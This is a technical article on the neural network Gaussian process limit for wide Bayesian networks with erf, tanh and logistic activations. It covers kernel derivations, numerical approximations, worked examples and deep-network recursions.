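# Gaussian-process approximations to the posterior of wide Bayesian neural networks with erf and sigmoidal activations

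## Bayesian neural networks, their posteriors and the Gaussian process limit

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fitted value for each. Bayes' rule combines the prior, which is the distribution before any data arrive, with the training examples to give the posterior. A prediction is the average of the outputs of many networks, weighted by their posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size. But when the hidden layers are very wide, the network's random functions are close to a Gaussian process, a type of random function for which the average reduces to linear algebra.

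The approximation is especially convenient for networks with S-shaped activation functions. With the error function (erf), which rises from −1 to 1, the limiting Gaussian process has an exact formula. Nearly the same formula works for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the logistic sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1, because both closely resemble rescaled error functions.

### The network and its posterior

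The basic model has one hidden layer of N units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the d numbers in the input x, adds an offset and applies the activation function φ. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

f(x) = b + N^(-1/2) Σ v_i φ(u_i·x + a_i), with i running from 1 to N.

Here u_i is the vector of input weights of unit i, a_i is its bias, v_i is its readout weight and b is the output bias. N is the network's width, and w stands for all (d + 2)N + 1 parameters. The quantity inside φ is the unit's pre-activation.

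Under the prior, all parameters are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The entries of u_i have variance σ_u², and a_i, v_i and b have variances σ_a², σ_v² and σ_b². Many authors leave out the factor N^(-1/2) and give the readout weights variance σ_v²/N, which is the same model. Some also divide σ_u² by d. These variances shape the functions drawn from the prior. A larger σ_u, for instance, makes them wigglier.

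The training data D are P pairs (x_μ, y_μ). The model treats each y_μ as f(x_μ) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance T, so the likelihood of the data is

p(D | w) ∝ exp(−Σ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² / 2T),

and the posterior is p(w | D) ∝ p(w) p(D | w). Physicists call T the temperature and write β for 1/T. A small T concentrates the posterior on networks that pass close to the data, and a very large T leaves the prior almost unchanged. The posterior also has a meaning for trained networks. As Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain, it describes networks after training by a noisy form of gradient descent, Langevin dynamics, once the weights have settled into equilibrium.

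The usual way to average over the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves randomly through the space of weights and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. MCMC is slow. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, used an efficient variant to train a network of 239,370 parameters on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, and 500 iterations took 11 days on one graphics processor. On a task with 3,000 training examples and 17,457 parameters, 4,000 iterations took 10 hours.

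### Weight space and function space

A distribution over weights implies a distribution over functions, which can look very different. Neal (1994) observed that the prior over weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that what matters is the prior over functions, partly because many weight settings compute the same function. Since erf and tanh are odd (φ(−z) = −φ(z)), reversing the signs of u_i, a_i and v_i together leaves the output unchanged. Swapping two units also leaves it unchanged. A generic function that a ten-unit erf network can compute therefore has 2^10 × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight settings, all equally probable under the prior.

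The posterior over weights has billions of separate peaks, so no single Gaussian describes it well. Some methods fit a Gaussian around one peak, but Neal warned in a 2022 talk that they capture the posterior's highly non-Gaussian shape poorly. The Gaussian process approximation applies instead to the network's outputs, whose distribution can be very nearly Gaussian even when the distribution of the weights is not.

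The change from weights to functions costs nothing in accuracy. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, showed why. The likelihood depends on w only through the vector of outputs at the training inputs, f = (f(x_1), …, f(x_P)). Integrating out the weights gives, for a new input x′,

p(f(x′) | D) ∝ ∫ p(D | f) p(f(x′), f) df.

At every width, the prediction requires the joint prior of P + 1 output values and no other information about the weights. This joint prior has a convenient formula in the limit of infinite width, but not at finite width.

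### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero everywhere, as it is for the networks here, the process is determined by its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance of its values at x and x′.

With a Gaussian process prior and Gaussian noise in the data, the integral above has an exact Gaussian solution. Its mean and variance come from solving linear equations with the P × P matrix K + T·I, where K holds the kernel for every pair of training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Time grows as P³ and memory as P². The width does not appear in these equations, which led Williams to remark that infinite networks may, paradoxically, be easier to compute with than finite ones. With 3,000 examples, the matrix has nine million entries, and an ordinary computer solves the equations in about a second.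 With 45,000, it has two billion entries and takes up 16 gigabytes in double precision.

Larger data sets need a further approximation. In *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026) used the Nyström method, which approximates the kernel matrix from a small set of anchor inputs, and handled 21,263 examples in about 1.5 seconds. On a second data set, their predictions did not improve when the sample grew from 10,000 to 50,000 and the number of anchors stayed the same. They suspect that the low-rank approximation had become the main source of error.

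### Neal's central limit argument

Neal gave the argument for the Gaussian limit in a University of Toronto technical report in March 1994 and later published it as a book chapter, *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1996).

1. Choose any n inputs x_1, …, x_n, training and test inputs alike, and hold them fixed while N grows.
2. Let s_i be the vector of contributions from hidden unit i, with entries v_i φ(u_i·x_k + a_i) for k = 1, …, n. The n outputs are then b plus N^(-1/2)(s_1 + … + s_N).
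3. The vectors s_1, …, s_N are independent and share one distribution, because every unit has its own weights and the same prior.
4. Each s_i has mean zero, because v_i has mean zero and is independent of the unit's other weights. The covariance of its entries for inputs x and x′ is σ_v² E[φ(z)φ(z′)], where z and z′ are the pre-activations of a single unit at the two inputs.
5. By the multivariate central limit theorem, N^(-1/2) times the sum of N such vectors approaches a Gaussian vector with the same covariance, provided that the covariance is finite. The Gaussian bias b adds σ_b² to every entry.
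6. The choice of inputs was arbitrary, so the limit is a Gaussian process, with kernel K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_v² E[φ(z)φ(z′)].

This limit is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Its kernel is given by the expectation in the last step, a two-dimensional Gaussian integral that has a closed form for erf. The vectors s_i are independent across units, but the entries of each s_i, which correspond to different inputs, are correlated because they share the same v_i and u_i. These correlations remain in K, and without them a training example would provide no information about the output at other inputs.

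The central limit argument requires the hidden units to be independent. The right variances are seldom known in practice, so modellers often give them a prior too, which breaks this independence. Williams considered a random σ_v² with an inverse-gamma distribution. The readout weights then have a joint t-distribution in which they all tend to be large or small together, so the central limit theorem no longer applies. One can instead use the Gaussian process at each fixed setting of the variances and average over the settings afterwards, which requires sampling a few variances rather than thousands of weights.

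Each unit's contribution must also have finite variance. Saturating activations meet this condition if the readout weights have finite variance. When |φ| never exceeds 1, as for erf, tanh and the logistic sigmoid, the variance of v_i φ(z) is at most σ_v², whatever the distribution of the input weights. The logistic sigmoid is always positive, but its contribution still has mean zero because the readout weight does. With a Cauchy prior on v_i, which is heavy-tailed and has infinite variance, the limit is not Gaussian even though the units are bounded.

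Finally, the readout weights must have variance of order 1/N once they absorb the factor N^(-1/2). With a fixed variance, the variance of the output would grow without limit as units were added. If the variance shrank faster than 1/N, the hidden layer would contribute nothing to the prior in the limit. Under the 1/N scaling, each unit contributes an amount of order N^(-1/2), so hidden units are "individually of no importance", as Neal puts it in the 2022 talk.

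Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves restate the theorem under weaker assumptions. They replace boundedness with a finite second moment, E[φ(z)²] < ∞, which also admits unbounded activations such as ReLU, max(0, z). The weights must be independent and centred with finite variance, but they need not be Gaussian. The output bias b is an exception because it is a single term that is not averaged with others, so the limit is exactly Gaussian only if b is Gaussian or absent. Erf and the sigmoids already satisfied the moment condition, so for them the gain is a wider choice of weight priors.

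A finite network's prior has a structure that helps to explain how the limit can fail. Hold the input weights and hidden biases fixed for a moment. The output is then a linear combination of the Gaussian variables v_i and b, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with kernel

K_N(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_v²/N) Σ φ(u_i·x + a_i) φ(u_i·x′ + a_i).

The input weights are random, so K_N is random too. Helias and colleagues therefore write the prior of a finite network as a weighted sum of Gaussians with different kernels. As N grows, K_N converges to K by the law of large numbers.

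### Three questions to keep apart

The theorem concerns the prior at a fixed set of inputs as the number of hidden units, N, goes to infinity. Someone with 500 hidden units and 2,000 training examples needs to know more. It is easy to confuse three questions: whether the prior over functions is nearly Gaussian, whether the posterior is nearly Gaussian, and whether the number of training examples, P, is much smaller than N.

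Explicit error bounds exist for the prior. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, start from an earlier bound that covers erf, tanh and the logistic sigmoid. When the network's outputs at n inputs are paired as closely as possible with those of the Gaussian process, the root-mean-square distance between them is at most a constant over √N, where the constant depends on the inputs. For polynomial activations they prove that this constant grows no faster than √n, so the total error is at most of order √(n/N). The bound is therefore useful only if N grows at least in proportion to n. The error per input is of order 1/√N however many inputs there are. The total error seems the safer guide for a posterior, because the likelihood is a product of factors from all P examples. Wiederhold et al.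 also point out that convergence at every finite set of inputs does not by itself imply convergence of the whole random function.

A nearly Gaussian prior does not guarantee a nearly Gaussian posterior. Conditioning on data discards most draws from the prior, and those that remain may be untypical, so an approximation that is good for typical draws could be poor for them. Neal (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, gives a small example with a linear classifier in which only 450 of 10,000 prior draws were compatible with seven data points. For fixed data, the exact posterior does converge to that of the Gaussian process as width goes to infinity, a result that *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) credits to Hron and colleagues. At finite width, the approximation could still be poor. Williams compared the predictions of finite sigmoidal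 networks with those of the matching Gaussian process, on data with a single input, and found that similar performance generally took hundreds of hidden units, though sometimes ten were enough. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) describes non-Gaussian tails and systematic departures from the NNGP's predictions in networks of finite width.

The size of P relative to N matters because the data can change the kernel. In the weighted sum of Gaussians, the posterior gives more weight to kernels K_N that fit the training labels well. According to Helias and colleagues, the log prior probability of a kernel other than K is of order −N, while the data contribute a term of order P. If P stays fixed as N grows, the prior term dominates and the kernel stays at K, whatever the labels are. If P and N grow together at a fixed ratio α = P/N, called the load, the two terms are of similar size and the labels shift the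 kernel. A network of 1,000 units may therefore have a prior that looks Gaussian at any handful of inputs and still depart from the NNGP posterior when it has 1,000 training examples. Deeper networks may need a smaller P/N for the NNGP approximation to hold. For deep linear networks, which have L hidden layers and no activation function, *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) cites earlier exact results in which the governing quantity is LP/N. At a width of 1,000 with 100 examples, LP/N is 0.1 for one hidden layer and 0.5 for five.

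## Computing the kernel for erf, tanh and logistic networks

For a network with one hidden layer, the NNGP kernel is K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_v² E[φ(Z)φ(Z′)], where Z and Z′ are the pre-activations of a single hidden unit at the inputs x and x′. Under the Gaussian prior they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their variances V and V′ and their covariance C therefore determine the expectation:

V = σ_a² + σ_u²‖x‖²

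V′ = σ_a² + σ_u²‖x′‖²

C = σ_a² + σ_u² x·x′

The kernel depends on two inputs only through their lengths and their inner product, however many dimensions they have. If some coordinates are likely to matter more than others, each can have its own weight variance σ_j², and the inner product becomes Σ σ_j² x_j x′_j.

Williams showed that K is also the exact prior covariance of the network's outputs at every width N. The width affects only how close their distribution is to Gaussian. Computing K for a given activation φ requires evaluating E[φ(Z)φ(Z′)].

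### The arcsine formula for erf

For φ = erf, Williams obtained a closed form:

E[erf(Z) erf(Z′)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2C / √((1 + 2V)(1 + 2V′)) ).

The error function has no elementary expression, but its derivative, erf′(z) = (2/√π) exp(−z²), has the shape of a Gaussian density. Williams uses this in a method he describes only in a footnote. He introduces a dummy parameter λ, differentiates the integral with respect to it, and then integrates by parts, which removes both error functions and leaves only Gaussian integrals. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) contains a full proof along these lines. In terms of V, V′ and C, the proof is as follows.

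1. Define I(λ) = E[erf(λZ) erf(Z′)]. Since erf(0) = 0, I(0) = 0. The quantity wanted is I(1).
2. Differentiate with respect to λ, which replaces the first error function with an exponential: I′(λ) = (2/√π) E[Z exp(−λ²Z²) erf(Z′)].
3. Absorb exp(−λ²Z²) into the joint density of Z and Z′. The product is another Gaussian density, multiplied by the constant (1 + 2λ²V)^(-1/2). Under the new density, the covariance of Z and Z′ is C/(1 + 2λ²V) and the variance of Z′ is V′ − 2λ²C²/(1 + 2λ²V).
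4. Integrate by parts. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, the average of Z g(Z′) equals their covariance times the average of g′(Z′). Taking g = erf turns the second error function into (2/√π) exp(−Z′²). If Z′ has variance W, the average of exp(−Z′²) is (1 + 2W)^(-1/2).
5. Multiply the factors together: I′(λ) = (4/π) C / ( (1 + 2λ²V) √((1 + 2λ²V)(1 + 2V′) − 4λ²C²) ).
6. Let s(λ) = 2λC / √((1 + 2λ²V)(1 + 2V′)). The expression in step 5 equals (2/π) s′(λ)/√(1 − s(λ)²), which is the derivative of (2/π) arcsin s(λ). Because s(0) = 0, integrating from λ = 0 to λ = 1 gives (2/π) arcsin s(1), which is Williams's formula.

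The formula can also be derived in a way that explains the terms 1 + 2V. Helias and colleagues point out that erf(z) is the average of the step function sign(z + ε) over Gaussian noise ε with variance 1/2. The expectation of erf(Z) erf(Z′) is therefore the expectation of a product of two signs, with independent noise added to Z and Z′. The noise raises the variances to V + 1/2 and V′ + 1/2 and leaves the covariance at C, so the noisy variables have correlation r = C/√((V + 1/2)(V′ + 1/2)). Two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so the product of their signs has mean (2/π) arcsin r. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of r by 2 recovers the formula. When V and V′ are much larger than 1/2, the noise has little effect, and an erf network has nearly the same kernel as a network of step functions.

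### An example with two inputs

Take the inputs x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1), with σ_u² = σ_a² = 1/2. Then V = V′ = 1 and C = 0.5. To get the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix, set both inputs equal, so that C is replaced by V:

E[erf(Z)²] = (2/π) arcsin(2/3) = 0.465.

The off-diagonal entry is

E[erf(Z) erf(Z′)] = (2/π) arcsin(1/3) = 0.216.

These are the entries of K when σ_v² = 1 and σ_b² = 0. The outputs at the two inputs have a correlation of 0.216/0.465 = 0.47, slightly below the pre-activations' correlation of 0.5. The inputs are perpendicular, so all of this correlation comes from the hidden biases, which are the same for both inputs.

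### Tanh and the logistic sigmoid

No simple closed form exists for tanh. The usual remedy relies on the resemblance between tanh and a rescaled error function:

tanh(x) ≈ erf(√π x/2).

The factor √π/2 gives both curves a slope of 1 at the origin. The error function levels off sooner, so it lies farther from zero than tanh everywhere else. The gap is largest near x = ±1.4, where it is about 0.035. Multiplying the pre-activations by √π/2 multiplies V, V′ and C by π/4, and the arcsine formula becomes

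E[tanh(Z) tanh(Z′)] ≈ (2/π) arcsin( (π/2)C / √((1 + πV/2)(1 + πV′/2)) ).

The logistic sigmoid needs no further approximation, because logistic(z) = 1/2 + (1/2) tanh(z/2) exactly. Multiplying out the product of two such terms gives a constant 1/4, two terms proportional to E[tanh(Z/2)] and E[tanh(Z′/2)], and (1/4) E[tanh(Z/2) tanh(Z′/2)]. The two middle terms vanish because tanh is odd and the pre-activations are symmetric about zero. Halving the pre-activations divides V, V′ and C by 4, so

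E[logistic(Z) logistic(Z′)] ≈ 1/4 + (1/2π) arcsin( (π/8)C / √((1 + πV/8)(1 + πV′/8)) ).

Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves use both formulas. Each formula is also the exact kernel of a slightly different network, with the rescaled error function as its activation, so it always gives a valid covariance matrix. The same algebra appears in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of Infinite Tree Ensembles* (2021), where a soft decision tree directs inputs using the function 1/2 + (1/2) erf(αz), and the result is exact, including the constant 1/4.

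For the two inputs above, the formulas can be compared with direct numerical integration of the true activations:

| Activation | Method | Diagonal | Off-diagonal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | exact formula | 0.465 | 0.216 | 0.466 |
| tanh | erf substitution | 0.418 | 0.198 | 0.472 |
| tanh | numerical integration | 0.394 | 0.186 | 0.473 |
| logistic | erf substitution | 0.295 | 0.273 | 0.922 |
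| logistic | numerical integration | 0.293 | 0.271 | 0.925 |

For tanh, the substitution makes both entries about 6% too large but leaves the correlation almost unchanged. The logistic entries look more accurate only because the exact constant 1/4 makes up most of each, and the part that varies with the inputs is about 5% too large.

### When to integrate numerically

The 6% error is close to the worst case for tanh. On the diagonal, the error is about 5% at V = 0.25 and 4% at V = 4. It disappears for very small V, where tanh and its substitute are both nearly equal to x, and for very large V, where both act like step functions. Because the error is almost a common factor, a slightly smaller σ_v² offsets most of it, so the substitution is good enough for most purposes if the modeller estimates σ_v² from the data.

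The substitution is less suitable when the prior variances are fixed and the aim is to measure how closely a particular tanh network follows its Gaussian process. The random kernel K_N of a finite network also differs from K, and an error in the formula could be mistaken for that difference. At V = 1, ignoring the output bias, the diagonal of K_N has a relative standard deviation of about 0.79/√N, which is 6% for about 170 units and 2.5% for 1,000. In a network of 1,000 tanh units, the substitution causes an error more than twice as large as the typical fluctuation due to finite width, so numerical integration is the better choice. It is also safer in deep networks, where the formula is applied once per layer and errors can accumulate.

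A simple improvement is to change the scale factor in the substitution, using erf(0.832x) instead of erf(0.886x). The diagonal entry at V = 1 is then correct, and the off-diagonal entry in the example is less than 1% too large. But the best factor depends on V, so this works well only if the inputs have similar lengths.

Han, Zandieh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations*, compiled a table of activations with known exact kernels. It includes erf, ReLU, sine and the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), but neither tanh nor the logistic sigmoid. For these two, the expectation is a smooth two-dimensional integral, and standard quadrature handles it well. Let ρ = C/√(VV′) be the correlation of the pre-activations, and write

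Z = √V s and Z′ = √V′ (ρs + √(1 − ρ²) t),

where s and t are independent standard Gaussians. Gauss–Hermite quadrature then replaces the averages over s and t with weighted sums over fixed points. With 20 points for each variable, a kernel entry takes 400 products. A data set of 3,000 examples has 4.5 million distinct entries and so needs 1.8 billion products, which is a modest calculation. Large V calls for more points, because the activation then changes abruptly between neighbouring points, but that is also where the substitution becomes accurate.

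Han and colleagues describe two ways to avoid a separate double integral for every entry. One, which they attribute to Lee and colleagues, is to tabulate the expectation on a grid of variances and covariances and interpolate. If all inputs have the same length, V is constant and the table needs only one dimension. The alternative is a series in powers of ρ:

E[φ(Z)φ(Z′)] = r_0(V) r_0(V′) + r_1(V) r_1(V′) ρ + r_2(V) r_2(V′) ρ² + …

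Each coefficient r_k(V) is a one-dimensional average of the activation multiplied by a Hermite polynomial, so it has to be computed only once per input. Han and colleagues extended an earlier series for unit-length inputs to inputs of any length by replacing the activation with a polynomial, and they bounded the resulting error. The truncated series still gives a valid covariance matrix because each of its terms is a valid covariance matrix. If each entry is computed by quadrature instead, rounding errors can produce small negative eigenvalues, although the noise variance T on the diagonal usually offsets them.

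For tanh at V = V′ = 1, the series begins 0.367ρ + 0.022ρ³ + 0.004ρ⁵, with no even terms because tanh is odd. The kernel is therefore nearly linear in ρ. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves report a correlation of 0.9999 between the tanh and logistic kernels as functions of ρ at unit variance. Near-linearity helps to explain this, since any two nearly straight lines are highly correlated. Their comparison also centres and rescales the curves first, which removes the constant 1/4, the largest difference between the two kernels.

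### The constant in the logistic kernel

In the example, the two logistic outputs have a correlation of 0.92, against 0.47 for tanh. The hidden units do not distinguish the inputs much less well. The difference comes from the average value of the logistic activation, which is 1/2 rather than zero. Substituting the identity for logistic(z) into the network gives

f(x) = b + N^(-1/2) Σ v_i/2 + N^(-1/2) Σ (v_i/2) tanh((u_i·x + a_i)/2).

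The middle term does not depend on x, so it shifts the whole function by a random constant, which is Gaussian with variance σ_v²/4 at every width. The kernel of a sum of two independent processes is the sum of their kernels (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). In the infinite-width limit, a draw from the logistic prior is therefore a random constant plus an independent draw from a tanh-type prior.

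The offset accounts for 85% of the prior variance in the example, and setting σ_b² to zero does not remove it. The offset has the same effect as adding σ_v²/4 to the variance of the output bias. A logistic network therefore has exactly the same kernel as a tanh network whose input weights, hidden biases and readout weights are half as large and whose output bias has variance σ_b² + σ_v²/4. Changing tanh to logistic while keeping the same variances thus adds a large random offset to the function, shrinks its variable part, and makes it change more slowly with x.

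The constant offset is often harmless in regression, because even a few examples greatly reduce uncertainty about the function's overall level. But it makes the kernel matrix less well conditioned. With P training examples, the offset contributes an eigenvalue of Pσ_v²/4 in the direction where all outputs move together, which is 750σ_v² when P = 3,000.

An odd activation avoids this constant only if its pre-activations have mean zero. Helias and colleagues give the average of erf(Z) for a Gaussian Z with mean μ and variance V as erf(μ/√(1 + 2V)). If the hidden biases had a prior mean of 1 and V were 1, the average activation would be 0.59. Because V depends on x, the average would too, and the extra term in the kernel would not be constant.

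### Where the functions vary and where they level off

Unlike many common kernels, the arcsine kernel is not stationary, meaning that it does not depend only on the difference x − x′. This is because the prior over the weights is centred on zero, which gives the origin of the input space a special role. For example, in an erf network with one input, σ_u = σ_a = 1 and no output bias, f(0) and f(5) have a correlation of 0.16, while f(5) and f(10) have a correlation of 0.98, even though both pairs of inputs are the same distance apart. Far from the origin, nearly every hidden unit is close to +1 or −1, so moving farther out changes little.

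Williams showed that when ‖x‖² and ‖x′‖² are much larger than (1 + 2σ_a²)/(2σ_u²), the expectation in the kernel approaches 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs in radians. It is near 1 for inputs in the same direction, near 0 for perpendicular inputs and near −1 for opposite inputs. A one-dimensional input has only two directions, so each function levels off above the output bias on one side and the same distance below it on the other. In higher dimensions, the function levels off along every ray from the origin, at a height that depends on the direction.

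Because of these plateaus, predictions with the arcsine kernel tend to stay near the value at the edge of the data as the input moves beyond the outermost training example in the same direction. Under a stationary kernel whose correlations decay with distance, such as the squared exponential, predictions far from the data return to the prior mean. The arcsine prior also depends on the location of the origin, so shifting all the inputs by a constant changes it. Centring the inputs before training puts the data where functions drawn from the prior vary most.

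Non-stationarity also complicates corrections for finite width. In *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020) describe the departure from a Gaussian process by adding non-Gaussian terms to the log probability of a function. They found that the coefficient of such a term is nearly constant when the limiting kernel is stationary; otherwise, it may vary with the inputs.

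Hidden biases are essential to this prior. If their variance σ_a² is zero, every erf or tanh network of any width computes an odd function plus the output bias, because negating x negates the output of every hidden unit. The model then cannot fit a function such as x², however much data it is given.

### Length scale and roughness

With one input, hidden unit i changes sign at x = −a_i/u_i and makes most of its transition over a distance of about 1/|u_i|. The prior variances therefore set two lengths:

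- The typical width of a transition is about 1/σ_u. This is the scale of the finest detail.
- Half of the units change sign within a distance σ_a/σ_u of the origin. The ratio a_i/u_i has a Cauchy distribution, so a few units change sign much farther out.

When σ_a is about 1 or less, the two lengths are similar and a typical function makes only a few broad turns. When σ_a is large, many narrow transitions are spread over a much wider region and the function can change direction many times. Changing σ_u alone only stretches or compresses the whole function along the x-axis, so doubling σ_u halves both the size of the details and the distance from the origin to the plateaus. The region of variation has a radius of roughly √(σ_a² + 1/2)/σ_u, which comes from Williams's condition for the limit above. Rasmussen and Williams plot sample functions for σ_a = 2 and three values of σ_u. The radius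 is about 2.1 for σ_u = 1, 0.71 for σ_u = 3 and 0.21 for σ_u = 10.

Williams tested finite networks with σ_u = 10 and σ_a = 2, using inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, and found that a good match generally took hundreds of hidden units. Only about one input in six fell within 0.21 of the origin. The functions changed rapidly in a narrow central region and were much flatter over most of the data, so the number of units he needed may not carry over to smoother priors.

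The slope of the functions can be calculated as well. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* derives E[erf′(Z) erf′(Z′)] in closed form, and for Z = Z′ it reduces to (4/π)(1 + 4V)^(-1/2). At the origin the input weight is independent of the pre-activation, so the mean squared slope there is σ_v²σ_u² times this expression with V = σ_a². Elsewhere the two are correlated, and for one input a similar Gaussian integral gives

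E[f′(x)²] = (4/π) σ_v² σ_u² (1 + 4σ_a²) / (1 + 4V)^(3/2).

For σ_u = σ_a = σ_v = 1, the root-mean-square slope falls from 0.75 at x = 0 to 0.16 at x = 3. Anyone who knows roughly how steep the target function should be can use the slope formula to rule out unsuitable variances before training.

Functions drawn from the Gaussian process are smooth at any finite σ_u. In his 2022 talk, Neal explained that with a smooth activation, the correlation between the outputs at two nearby inputs falls below 1 by an amount proportional to the square of the distance between the inputs. With step-function units, the drop is proportional to the distance itself, and the functions are locally Brownian, so they are continuous but too jagged to have a slope anywhere.

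Large input weights and hidden biases take an erf network from one behaviour towards the other, because erf(mz) approaches a step function as m grows. The correlations between f(0) and f at two nearby inputs show the change:

| σ_u and σ_a | Correlation of f(0) and f(0.1) | Correlation of f(0) and f(0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| both 1 | 0.994 | 0.976 |
| both 100 | 0.942 | 0.880 |

In the first row, doubling the distance multiplies the drop by about four, from 0.006 to 0.024. In the second, it roughly doubles the drop, from 0.058 to 0.120, as for Brownian functions. The functions in the second row are still smooth at distances well below 1/σ_u = 0.01, but this smoothness is undetectable in a data set whose inputs are farther apart than that. The effect requires both variances to grow together. If σ_u grows while σ_a stays fixed, the region of variation shrinks towards the origin and the function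 becomes almost flat on either side of it. By choosing the activation and the prior on the input weights, Neal (1994) also obtained fractional Brownian functions, whose roughness can be adjusted.

A network with many inputs can unintentionally produce rough functions. If x has 100 components of typical size 1, ‖x‖² is about 100, and with σ_u = 1 the pre-activations have a variance of about 100. Nearly all hidden units are then saturated, and the kernel is close to that of a step-function network. Dividing σ_u² by the number of inputs prevents this.

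High dimension also makes the variances harder to estimate from data. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves note that separating σ_u² from σ_a² depends on inputs having different lengths, since V = σ_a² + σ_u²‖x‖². If the input components are independent, the relative spread of the inputs' lengths shrinks like 1/√d, and the angles between inputs cluster around a typical value at the same rate. Quite different variances can then produce almost the same kernel matrix.

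The function tanh(a + b x·x′), which many software libraries call the sigmoid kernel, is not the kernel of a tanh or logistic network. Rasmussen and Williams point out that it is never positive definite, so it cannot be the covariance function of a Gaussian process.

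## Extending the kernel to deep networks and choosing prior variances

In a deep network, each hidden layer receives the outputs of the layer below, and the kernel can be computed in the same order. Suppose there are L hidden layers of widths N_1, …, N_L. The first layer has pre-activations z_i^(1)(x) = u_i·x + a_i, as before. Each later layer has

z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) = b_i + N_ℓ^(-1/2) Σ_j w_ij φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x)),

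with new weights of variance σ_w² and new biases of variance σ_b² in every layer. The network's output is layer L + 1. If K_ℓ is the covariance of the pre-activations in layer ℓ, the infinite-width recursion is

K_1(x, x′) = σ_a² + σ_u² x·x′

K_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(Z)φ(Z′)],

where Z and Z′ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K_ℓ. For erf, the arcsine formula supplies the expectation:

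K_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = σ_b² + (2σ_w²/π) arcsin( 2K_ℓ(x, x′) / √((1 + 2K_ℓ(x, x))(1 + 2K_ℓ(x′, x′))) ).

The kernel of the output is K_(L+1). Each hidden layer adds one arcsine per pair of inputs, so ten hidden layers and 3,000 examples require about 45 million arcsines, which take a few seconds to compute.

### Why every hidden layer must widen

Neal's central limit argument does not carry over directly to the second hidden layer. The units in that layer all receive the same random outputs from the first layer, so at finite width they are independent only when those outputs are held fixed. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the layers become infinitely wide one at a time, starting nearest the input. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the stronger result that the Gaussian-process limit holds when all the layers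 widen together.

Their theorem covers any fixed number of hidden layers and any countable set of inputs. The weights and biases must be independent Gaussians with the scaling above, and the activation must be continuous with |φ(z)| ≤ c + m|z| for some constants c and m. Erf, tanh and the logistic sigmoid meet this condition with m = 0. As the widths of all hidden layers go to infinity, at any relative rates, the output converges in distribution to a Gaussian process with kernel K_(L+1). The proof uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. The main task is to show, layer by layer, that the dependence between units disappears quickly enough. Convergence may be slower in deeper networks, because in simulations by Matthews and colleagues with ReLU units, the distance from the Gaussian process at a given width grew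 with depth.

If one hidden layer keeps H units while the others become infinitely wide, its pre-activations become H independent draws from a Gaussian process, and the layers above take these random values as inputs. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, proved that the limit is then a composition of Gaussian processes, one applied to the output of another, rather than a single Gaussian process. As in other networks of finite width, the prior is a mixture of Gaussians with different kernels, so it has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. For a narrow layer of erf units just below the output, with pre-activation variance 1 and no output bias, the excess kurtosis (zero for a Gaussian) is about 1.7/H.

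As H grows, the random kernel converges to a deterministic one and the model reduces to the ordinary NNGP. A narrow layer also makes the outputs of a multi-output network dependent. Their squares are correlated, whereas in the NNGP limit the outputs are independent. In the ReLU networks that Agrawal and colleagues analysed, this correlation falls roughly as 1/H.

The composition is sometimes the better model. On three small data sets, Agrawal and colleagues found that ReLU networks with a finite-width bottleneck (1,024, 8 and 64 units) gave the training data a higher probability than the NNGP did. But the NNGP formula can't be expected to describe such a network. Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?*, proved that if every layer is a Gaussian process of fixed dimension d with a squared-exponential kernel, the prior stays non-Gaussian even at infinite depth when the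 length scale is below a threshold of order √d. Above the threshold, the functions become constant.

### How the variance changes with depth

For a single input, the erf recursion involves only the variance V_ℓ = K_ℓ(x, x):

V_(ℓ+1) = σ_b² + (2σ_w²/π) arcsin( 2V_ℓ/(1 + 2V_ℓ) ).

The right-hand side is a concave function of V_ℓ, and its slope at zero is 4σ_w²/π. Without biases, therefore, the behaviour changes at σ_w² = π/4, or about 0.785:

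- Below π/4, the variance shrinks to zero geometrically. At σ_w² = 0.5, it eventually falls by a factor of 0.64 per layer.
- At exactly π/4, it still goes to zero, but only as 1/(2ℓ), as Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, showed.
- Above π/4, it approaches a single non-zero value V*, whatever the length of the input, provided the variance in the first layer is not zero.

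At σ_w² = 1, V* is 0.142. The distance from V* shrinks by about 21% per layer once it is small, so most information about input lengths is gone after ten layers. Any bias variance above zero gives exactly one positive V*.

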